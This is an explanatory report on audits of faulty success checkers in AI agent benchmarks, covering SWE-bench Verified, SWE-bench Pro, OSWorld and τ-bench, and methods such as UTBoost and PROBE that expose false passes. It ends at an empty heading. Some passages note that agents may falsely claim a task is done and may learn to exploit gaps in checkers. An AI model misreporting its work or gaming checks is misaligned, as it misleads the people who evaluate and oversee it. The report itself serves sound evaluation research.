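# Audits of faulty success checkers in agent benchmarks

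## How agent benchmarks decide whether a task was done

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, each with a working environment and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. Developers use the scores to compare models and track progress. Because a benchmark can hold hundreds of tasks and developers run many agents on each, the grading is usually done by a program, a set of tests or another language model rather than by a person. Benchmark papers call this part a grader, a verifier, an evaluator or a reward function. In this report, *checker* means any of these.

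Since 2024, several audits have shown that checkers accept wrong or even empty work and reject correct work. To follow these audits, readers need to know how a checker decides whether a task was done.

### One episode

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. In one task, a user wants to delete Amazon's cookies from the Chrome browser. The benchmark's software first restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a saved snapshot and opens the programs the task needs. The agent receives the instruction in plain English together with a screenshot. It replies with an action, which is a line of code that, for example, clicks on a point on the screen or types a word. The machine carries out the action, the agent gets a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a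 limit on steps (15 in the original experiments). A run from the instruction to the final state of the machine is called an *episode*. Its record, the *trajectory*, contains the messages, actions, tool outputs and, in some benchmarks, screenshots.

The checker then runs. For the cookie task, it is a script that fetches the browser's cookie data from the virtual machine and looks for entries from Amazon. The agent scores 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise, although some OSWorld scripts award a fraction for partial success. The agent's benchmark score is its average over all tasks. The script checks only what the agent left behind. An agent that also deleted every other site's cookies would still score 1, unless the script tested for that. Xie and colleagues needed 134 different evaluation functions to cover their tasks, each a small program that can have its own faults.

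Designers have good reason to check the end state rather than the steps an agent took to reach it. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that many earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a reference sequence and so disregarded other ways of reaching the same goal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, likewise recommends grading what the agent produced, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It also warns against relying on the agent's own account, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

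Agents behave differently from run to run, so many benchmarks repeat each task several times and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of this random variation, but it does not correct a faulty checker, which makes the same mistake whenever the agent submits the same kind of work.

### Kinds of checker

Coding benchmarks mostly rely on *hidden tests*, short programs that the agent does not see and that its code must pass. Suppose the agent has to repair a calendar program that crashes when someone adds one month to 31 January. After the agent stops, the checker runs a test that adds the month and requires the result to be 28 February. It also runs older tests that check the rest of the program, and the agent succeeds only if every test passes. Usually a human programmer has already fixed the same fault, and the tests come from that work. A benchmark's own correct answer is called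 its *reference solution*. In coding benchmarks, this is the human fix, also called the *gold patch*.

A second method compares the final state of a database or machine with a stored one. For example, if a hotel guest asks to move a booking from Friday to Saturday, the checker compares the agent's database with a copy in which the benchmark's developer has already made the change. Any difference counts as failure, so the method works only if the task has a single correct end state. To meet this condition, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, reworded each simulated customer's instructions until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent so that they could inspect the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded.

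If a task ends in an answer, the checker can compare its text with a stored answer. Suppose an agent must find out how many people joined a firm in March, and the stored answer is "12". An exact match rejects "twelve" and "12 people". A looser rule that passes any reply containing the stored answer accepts "12 people", but it also accepts "112" and a reply that lists every number from 1 to 20.

When an answer can be worded in too many acceptable ways for any such rule, designers use an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to decide whether the attempt succeeded. A judge checking whether a summary covers all four decisions of a meeting can recognise each decision in any phrasing, but it may also approve a fluent summary that contains only three. Anthropic's guide notes that judges cost more than code and can give different verdicts on the same work, and it advises developers to calibrate them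 against human experts.

Newer benchmarks often mix these methods. *SWE-Together* (2026) scores code with a rubric, a list of criteria that its designers set before any agent attempts the task, because tests alone can enforce incidental details of the code or require behaviour that nobody requested. In *sudo L7* (2026), 44 of the 60 tasks combine a rubric grader with fixed checks, usually the software project's existing tests.

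Five benchmarks recur in the audits. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The agent edits the project's code, which must then pass tests that failed before the human fix, as well as tests of what already worked. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Its checkers match strings, use an LLM judge or run code that inspects a page or database. OSWorld covers desktop work across applications, and its scripts examine files, settings and program data. In τ-bench (also written tau-bench), the agent follows a written company policy while serving customers of a shop or an airline, played by a language model. The checker compares the final database with the expected one stored with the task and searches the agent's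 messages for required strings, such as a sum of money. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as building the Linux kernel from source. Its tests are added to the agent's environment only after the agent has finished, according to Terminal-Bench's *task overview*. In version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the agent fails a task if any test fails, as Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0* explains.

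### False passes and false fails

A *false pass* occurs when the checker accepts an attempt that does not fulfil the task, and a *false fail* occurs when it rejects an attempt that does. Most papers call these "false positives" and "false negatives". The calendar repair can produce both. One agent writes code that returns 28 February for every year and passes, because no test covers a leap year. Another repairs the fault but fails because its code returns the date as 2026-02-28, while the test requires 28/02/2026, a format not given in the instruction.

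Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a τ-bench agent can break the policy by entering a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. Checkers can also reject correct answers. Anthropic describes one for CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers, that penalised "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic corrected the grading, dealt with ambiguous and irreproducible tasks, and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, so not all of the gain came from fixing false fails.

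Calling a checker's verdict false requires a standard other than the checker. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) measure errors against the reward the designer intended, and they observe that this standard is itself a choice. If a checker passes a correct answer reached through faulty steps, that is a false pass when the designer cares about sound reasoning but a true pass when only the answer matters.

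The effect on a score follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of attempts that really fulfil the task, *a* the share of bad attempts that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of good attempts that it rejects. Then

measured score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

False passes raise an agent's score and false fails lower it, by amounts that depend on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 10%, so the checker passes 10% of failed attempts and fails 10% of successful ones. A weak agent that succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts gets 36 true passes and 6 false ones, for a score of 42. A strong agent that succeeds in 90 gets 81 true passes and 1 false one, for a score of 82. The checker raises the weak agent's score by 2 points and lowers the strong agent's by 8, which reduces the gap between them from 50 points to 40. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied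 by 1 − *a* − *b*.

This assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for both agents, which is doubtful. A more capable agent may find valid solutions that the designer never considered. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. More capable agents may also be better at finding gaps in the checker.

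The same example shows why error rates from different audits may not be comparable. The weak agent's 6 false passes are 10% of its bad attempts, 6% of all its attempts and 14% of its passes. With the same checker, only about 1% of the strong agent's passes are false. An auditor who rereads only passed attempts can measure the share that are false, but that share depends on both the checker and the agent. The auditor also can't find false fails this way.

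### Outcome validity and task validity

A wrong score can also come from the task itself. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, separates two conditions. *Outcome validity* holds if the checker reports success exactly when the agent did the task. *Task validity* holds if an agent can do the task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A score is evidence of ability only if both hold.

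An OSWorld task about a computer's battery percentage shows how task validity and outcome validity can fail separately. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found the task impossible because the folder where the operating system keeps battery data was empty on the virtual machine. A checker that fails every attempt is correct, since no agent has done the task, so outcome validity holds. Task validity is broken because the failures don't measure skill. If the machine did have battery data but the checker's script looked in the wrong settings file, a skilled agent could do the task and an unskilled one could not, as the designer intended, but the checker would fail them both, so only outcome validity would be broken.

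Task validity can also fail when a shortcut lets an agent pass without the ability being tested, for example because someone left the answer in a file the agent can read. Some defects affect both kinds of validity. In τ-bench, some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, and the right response is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues count this against both kinds because the agent can pass without knowing the policy, and an unchanged database is too trivial a state to prove that it understood the request.

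### Uses of the verdicts beyond leaderboards

Checker verdicts affect more than published rankings. Developers also train models on them. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a task many times, the checker's verdict on each attempt is the reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random checker errors mostly slow this learning, while false passes that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. They report a controlled experiment on arithmetic in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python". The model's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Verdicts can also serve as evidence when a developer or a government weighs whether a model is safe to release. CVE-Bench, for example, measures whether agents can exploit real weaknesses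 in web applications, so a false fail makes a model look less dangerous than it is. Researchers can also use verdicts to score an *overseer*, which is a person, a model or a person helped by a model who judges whether an agent's work is right. The verdict is then the *label*, the answer that the researchers treat as true.

This last use draws on *sandwiching*, an experiment in which overseers less able than experts judge a model's work with assistance, and researchers score their judgments against a trusted answer. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the overseers and that of the experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the answer keys of two existing question sets in place of the experts, and an experiment on agents' work can use the checker's verdict in the same way. If the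 checker passes a faulty repair and the overseer rejects it, the experiment records the overseer's correct judgment as a mistake.

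## Expert review of tasks and tests: SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The most direct way to check whether hidden tests are fair is to have programmers read them alongside the task description and the reference solution. OpenAI has organised three such audits, one of SWE-bench in 2024 and two of its successors in 2026. Each found many tests that reject correct code. The percentages are similar but not directly comparable, because OpenAI chose the tasks for review differently each time.

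### The 2024 screening of SWE-bench

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. One such capability was doing software work without human help, and a benchmark that wrongly failed agents would understate it. While testing agents, OpenAI's staff noticed that some failures came from badly built tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. The programmers who handled the report decided to phase the setting out, so the hidden test requires the code to show a warning that `copy` is going away, in the exact words they agreed on in their discussion. An agent sees only the user's report, so it could reasonably make the setting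 work and fail the test. It would also fail if it guessed that a warning was needed but worded it differently.

To find such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience. Each first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that the company's engineers had carefully labelled. The developers then reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench's 2,294, with three developers working separately on each task. The two main questions were whether the description left out too much and whether the tests could reject a valid solution. Developers answered each with a rating from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. They also estimated how long a programmer would take to solve the task and could report any other serious problem in a free-text field.

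OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one developer's objection was enough to discard a task. By this rule, 38.3% of tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid work. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. From the roughly 540 remaining, it kept as many as it could of those estimated to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random. The resulting 500 tasks are SWE-bench Verified.

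Under this rule, 61.1% is the share of tasks in which at least one of three developers saw a serious risk of false fails, which is probably higher than the share that really had unfair tests. If each developer wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, and their mistakes were independent, at least one of the three would object to 27% of sound tasks. OpenAI said the filter was probably overzealous and accepted losing good tasks to get a cleaner set.

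GPT-4o's best score was 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Discarding hard tasks could produce the same increase, so OpenAI also compared scores within bands of estimated repair time. Scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which a larger share of easy tasks would not explain. This supports OpenAI's view that the screening removed impossible tasks, although the bands are broad and the discarded tasks may have been the harder ones within each.

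The screening was much less suited to finding false passes. Neither rating question covered whether a wrong solution could pass, so developers who noticed weak tests could report them only in the free-text field.

### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding benchmark for new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark.

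The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too *narrow* because they enforced a detail of the code that the description did not give. In 26 (18.8%), they were too *wide* because they checked for functions that the description did not mention. The other 7 flawed tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous problems.

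The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint checks Python code, and a part of it called pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declares that `a` is a string, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden test file begins by importing that function, but the task description never mentions it. An agent can produce the right diagram with a function of a different name, or with no new function. The import then causes an error, and the agent fails before any test in the file has run.

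The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task asks for. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the bug report, the function misses the solution 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. If *a* = 289, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, the function should return 0, because 0⁵ is 0 and 289 is 17 × 17, so both leave remainder 0. The human fix addressed this report and two others, and also extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The tests cover all three reports, but the agent receives only the one about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often made the requested repair but failed the tests for the other two reports.

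All 138 tasks had passed the 2024 screening, so none of the three original reviewers had rated their tests as severely unfair. The later reviewers may have reached a different result partly because they had more to look at. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI researchers, Olivia Watkins said she believed the later reviewers could see the models' solutions. She explained that a flaw is much easier to find by comparing a test with a strong agent's best attempt than by reading the test alone. Her colleague Mia Glaese thought that three reviews per task might have been too few. Seeing the models' solutions could also make reviewers too lenient towards the agent, since they may look for reasons to excuse a plausible solution that failed.

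### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's error rate

Suppose one task has a test that requires an unstated function name, and another has tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. An audit of failed tasks is likely to include the first task, because most agents fail it, but not the second, because most agents pass it. Such an audit will find many false fails and almost no false passes, whatever the benchmark's true mix of errors.

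For the same reason, the 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, so at least that share of the benchmark is flawed if the reviewers judged them correctly. The auditors did not reread the other 362 tasks, and some of those may have unfair tests that o3 happened to satisfy. Applying 59.4% to the whole benchmark would imply another 215 flawed tasks among those that o3 solved reliably, where tests that reject correct work should be rarer. The 16.4% also counts tasks, so it does not measure how often the checker rejects correct solutions. An agent can still pass a flawed task by choosing the expected name.

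An auditor can avoid the selection problem by reviewing every task, or a random sample, without looking at the scores. OpenAI's 2024 screening used a random sample, so its 61.1% figure applies to the original SWE-bench as a whole, though by a very loose standard. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reviewed all 2,265 usable tasks in SWE-Gym, a training collection, using AI reviewers that never saw how often models passed each task.

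Secondary accounts also sometimes misreport the direction of the error. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* says the 59.4% figure means that correct fixes fail and wrong fixes pass, but only the first claim is right. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) correctly describes the finding as tests that reject correct submissions, and treats tests that are too weak as the opposite problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise cites the audit as evidence of a mismatch between descriptions and tests. The audit therefore suggests that agents solved more of these tasks than their scores show, but it isn't evidence that their passes were undeserved.

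### How training exposure helps a model pass unfair tests

The audit also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If a test requires a name that the task description does not contain, a model can pass only by getting the name from somewhere else.

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, which also supply much of the text used to train models, so a model may have seen the bug report, the human fix and the notes announcing it. In django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI read GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task. The model wrote that `edit_only` had been added to Django around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that it expected hidden tests to check the new behaviour.

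Suppose two models are equally skilled, but only one saw Django's release notes in training. Both write code that does what the description asks, but only the one that remembers `edit_only` passes. That model deserves to pass because its code works, so the error is the false fail given to the other model. In the formula from the previous section, the two models have different values of *b*, the share of good attempts that the checker rejects, so the benchmark shows a difference in skill that doesn't exist. Task validity also fails, because passing depends on memory.

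To see how widespread such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. All three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one Django task when given little more than the task's ID. GPT-5's prompts could have revealed the answer, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

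These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. A model that remembers an easy fix might have found it anyway. The effect of having seen the material is clearest when a model uses names that the task doesn't state, although it can sometimes guess a conventional name.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most 83.6%. In an April 2026 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, put the best score at 93.9%, reached by an Anthropic model. Another participant asked how a score that high could be consistent with OpenAI's audit. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least 50 of the 82. Either exposure to the answers is helping a good deal, or many of the flawed tasks are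 less difficult than the reviewers thought, or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which is consistent with either explanation.

### The July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI has an interest in the choice of benchmark because these benchmarks rank its own products. However, Latent Space noted that OpenAI's models trailed competitors on SWE-bench Pro, so the choice did not obviously favour the company.

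Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from 1,865 longer tasks, some of them from private code. Bing Liu, Scale's head of research and a co-author of the benchmark, agreed with OpenAI's criticisms of SWE-bench Verified. He said those problems were a main reason for building Pro, according to Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. The tasks include a list of requirements meant to supply details that the original bug report left out. When OpenAI questioned models, it also found far less memorised material from Pro than from Verified, and no model could recite a complete human fix.

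The best models' score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit that followed. An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents examined each task with access to the project's code, so they could run the tests and check whether the surrounding code supplied a detail missing from the description. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In this review, 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were judged broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion from the description, tests and human fix before seeing any of the automated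 analysis. Here, 249 tasks (34.1%) were judged broken. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

The reviewers sorted the problems into four categories. Two of them, "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", correspond to the February audit's narrow and wide tests. A third covers descriptions that mislead the agent or contradict the tests. In one such task, the agent has to write code that formats a table of contents. The description specifies one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

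The fourth category, low-coverage tests, is the one that produces false passes, because these tests check too little of the requested work and an incomplete solution can succeed. The two reviews differed most on this category. Low coverage was the label engineers most often chose on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, about 69, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%, about 30 tasks. The engineers were also more likely to give a task several labels. Missing tests may be easier for reviewers to overlook because a false pass, unlike a false fail, leaves no error message to investigate.

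OpenAI reports that where the agent-assisted review had assigned a problem category, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it 74% of the time. This figure measures agreement on what was wrong with a task, not on whether the task was broken at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes it more broadly, reporting that the two sides agreed in 74% of cases. The reviews were also not fully independent, since both started from the same 286 tasks and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

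The 30% estimate is a share of the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from February. It still depends on the filter, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which again makes false fails easier to find. Some of the 445 tasks may have weak tests that nobody has noticed. Finding those takes a different approach, such as UTBoost's, which runs stronger tests on solutions that have already passed.

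OpenAI traced the faults to how these benchmarks are made. Programmers write tests for a change after agreeing on its details, often through long discussion, and have no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and named no replacement, but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) repairs or drops faulty tasks and keeps 642 of the 731 tasks.

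### The case for keeping flawed benchmarks

A benchmark with unfair tests can still rank two models correctly when the gap between them is large. Suppose that 16.4% of tasks are impossible for every model, and that two models would otherwise solve 40% and 90% of the set. If the bad tasks are spread evenly, the models score about 33% and 75%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 42, but the better model is still clearly ahead. By contrast, a two-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is only 10 tasks, far fewer than the 31 nearly impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved, so a difference in training exposure could account for the whole lead.

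Glaese similarly said in the Latent Space interview that SWE-bench Verified was very valuable when models solved around 20% of it. By 80%, she said, further gains had begun to reflect an agent's ability to guess the name of a function.

SWE-bench's makers are more optimistic about how long the benchmark will stay useful. According to Latent Space, they consider it saturated at 87% to 95%, above the 83.6% that would be the maximum score if all 82 flawed tasks were impossible. On Hacker News, Press accepted that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9% but argued that developers whose models scored lower still had room to improve. He also pointed to newer benchmarks from the same team. Another participant objected that this did not answer OpenAI's complaint about tests that reject valid solutions. The objection is fair, because a weaker model's remaining failures include those tasks, and its score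 may rise towards 93.9% because it learns the names the tests expect.

In June 2026, Press (2026) also defended the use of public data. He argued that models' scores of close to 0% when such a benchmark first appears show that they have not memorised the answers. This is good evidence about those first models, but weaker evidence about models trained years later, after the tasks and their solutions have spread across the web. OpenAI's questioning showed that some of these later models could recite the fixes.

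Other evaluators continue to use the benchmark with caution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the research group's runs on the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own systems. In a separate review of the benchmark, Epoch AI rates the contamination risk as high and notes that most of the problems would take an engineer less than an hour. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, asked maintainers of software projects to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. It found that many would not be accepted, but did not conclude that the benchmark is uninformative. It advises people forecasting AI progress to treat benchmark scores as one piece of evidence among several.

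## Stronger tests run on solutions that had already passed

OpenAI's reviewers looked for weak tests by reading them. A more direct way to find false passes on coding tasks is to collect the code changes, or *patches*, that a checker has accepted and examine them more strictly. SWE-bench suits this method because its maintainers publish the patches that agents submit to the leaderboard.

In an early study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers independently compared 251 patches with the human fixes. SWE-agent, an agent running on GPT-4, had passed tasks in the original SWE-bench with these patches. The researchers judged 78 of them (31%) to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong part of the code, and blamed weak tests. For another 82 (33%), the issue report or its comments already gave the solution. Those patches may well be correct, so they are a problem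 of task validity rather than false passes.

The study's headline result is a fall in the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. The lower rate excludes both groups of patches, but the two rates also start from different sets. The 12.47% is 286 solved tasks out of 2,294, of which the team reviewed only the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. The 3.97% counts only the 91 patches that survived the review, so it treats the 35 unreviewed patches as failures. The paper elsewhere gives 5.49%, which counts them as successes. Starting from the 251 reviewed patches, removing only the 78 that passed because of weak tests would lower the rate from 10.9% to 7.5%.

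Reading has to start again with every new patch. A test, once written, works on all later submissions too.

### UTBoost

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests. The model receives the issue, the original tests and a map of the project's files, and picks the three files where new tests most likely belong. It then narrows the choice to particular functions and lines, and writes tests for that spot. The researchers sampled 61 answers per task, mostly at settings that make the model's output more varied.

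A new test also needs a standard of correctness. UTBoost used the human fix as that standard and ran the same tests on two copies of the project, one with the human fix and one with the agent's patch. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and both patches and decided together whether the original tests had missed something.

One patch that failed the stronger tests was for seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its function `PolyFit` fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, and the task was to make it handle missing data. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from the *x* and *y* columns separately, then raises an error if the columns differ in length. The original test has missing data in both columns. If two of ten points lack both values, for example, each column shrinks to eight and the patch passes. The new test has missing data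 only in *x*. If one of ten *x* values is missing, nine remain against ten *y* values, and the patch raises an error even though nine complete points are available. The human fix handles this input. The original verdict was a false pass because the patch doesn't handle missing data as the task required.

The new tests exposed gaps in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed OpenAI's screening. The benchmark had accepted 584 agent patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. That percentage applies only to the 26 tasks, so the share of wrong patches among all accepted ones must be much lower.

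The researchers also found 79 patches, including two of the 92, that had been wrongly accepted for a different reason. SWE-bench determines which tests passed by reading the log that the test program prints, and its log reader misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Yu, Zhu and colleagues corrected the reader, which changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* rightly treats the two repairs separately, since only the added tests cover behaviour that the benchmark had never checked.

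With each patch counted once, the two repairs together rejected 169 previously accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. As a result, 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and 40.9% on the Lite leaderboard changed rank. Scores moved much less. The leading agent on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied. Many entries were less than a point apart, so a few patches were enough to reorder them.

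### Differences from the human fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied all 877 patches that three agents had used to pass tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmer changed along with the fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. The researchers first ran every existing test file in each project, which rejected 68 patches (7.8%) and lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

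This is firm evidence of false passes, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the human-written fix passes them. The researchers also ignored tests of coding style and reran the relevant tests 20 times on the human fix to exclude any that fail at random.

They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with either the agent's patch or the human fix and fail with the other. It found a difference in behaviour in 260 of the 877 cases (29.6%). The projects' full test suites had missed 215 of these.

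A difference does not necessarily mean the patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not decide about the remaining 51 because the issues did not specify which behaviour was wanted. One of these undecided patches fixes a crash in the plotting library matplotlib that occurred when users tried to save a figure object for later use. It discards the figure's link to its drawing surface, so the link is missing when the figure is loaded again, while the human fix keeps it available. Both stop the crash, and the issue does not mention what should happen to the link.

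Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. For example, SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. One agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are wrong. Adding the 23 wrong patches that only the full test suites caught brings the total to about 97, or 11% of all accepted patches. Wang and colleagues estimate that accepting these patches inflates the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (6.2 in their abstract). If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%, so the estimate depends heavily on how one treats unwritten requirements.

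Later work does not always keep this distinction. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites 29.6% as the share of accepted patches that are incorrect, nearly three times Wang and colleagues' estimate.

### Tests built from deliberately wrong fixes

Comparing agents' patches with the human fix can reveal a gap in the tests only if some agent has written a faulty patch that passes because of that gap. Two studies from 2026 avoid this limit by introducing a small fault into the human fix. If the faulty version, called a *mutant*, still passes, the tests have a gap. A language model then writes a test that the human fix passes and the mutant fails.

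One example comes from Astropy, an astronomy library that reads a data format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The task was to make Astropy ignore capitalisation when reading this format. The human fix accepts "NO", "no", "No" and "nO". The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", but it passes because the original tests don't include the other two.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined mutants with tests aimed at lines of code the original tests did not reach. They reran 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%) across 251 tasks, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks, but its tests were no stricter. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, each solved by at least one agent, the average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

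Li and colleagues' method, PROBE, produces mutants by applying 32 mechanical edits, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and by asking a language model for plausible mistakes. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one mutant passed every original test. This figure measures gaps in the tests, whether or not any agent made the corresponding mistake. PROBE added 1,014 tests across 211 tasks, and these rejected 329 previously accepted patches from ten leading agents, about 8.5% of those agents' passes.

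Several agents appear in both studies. The table shows the percentage scores on SWE-bench Verified for the five that did best on the original tests. The UTBoost column comes from Li and colleagues, who reran UTBoost with a newer model.

| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost | With PROBE | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
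| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

The stronger tests produce different rankings of the agents as well as different scores. TRAE leads this group under PROBE but comes third under SWE-ABS. The methods also reject mostly different patches. In Li and colleagues' comparison, UTBoost's tests rejected 129 patches and PROBE's rejected 329, with only 14 in common. A ranking based on any one of these test sets is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the original.

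The added tests can only turn passes into failures, and the unfair tests that OpenAI found still reject correct work, so 62.2% is not an estimate of the top agent's true success rate. The agents are from 2025 and scored below 80%, so the share of false passes may differ for the newer models that score above 90%.

### When the added test is at fault

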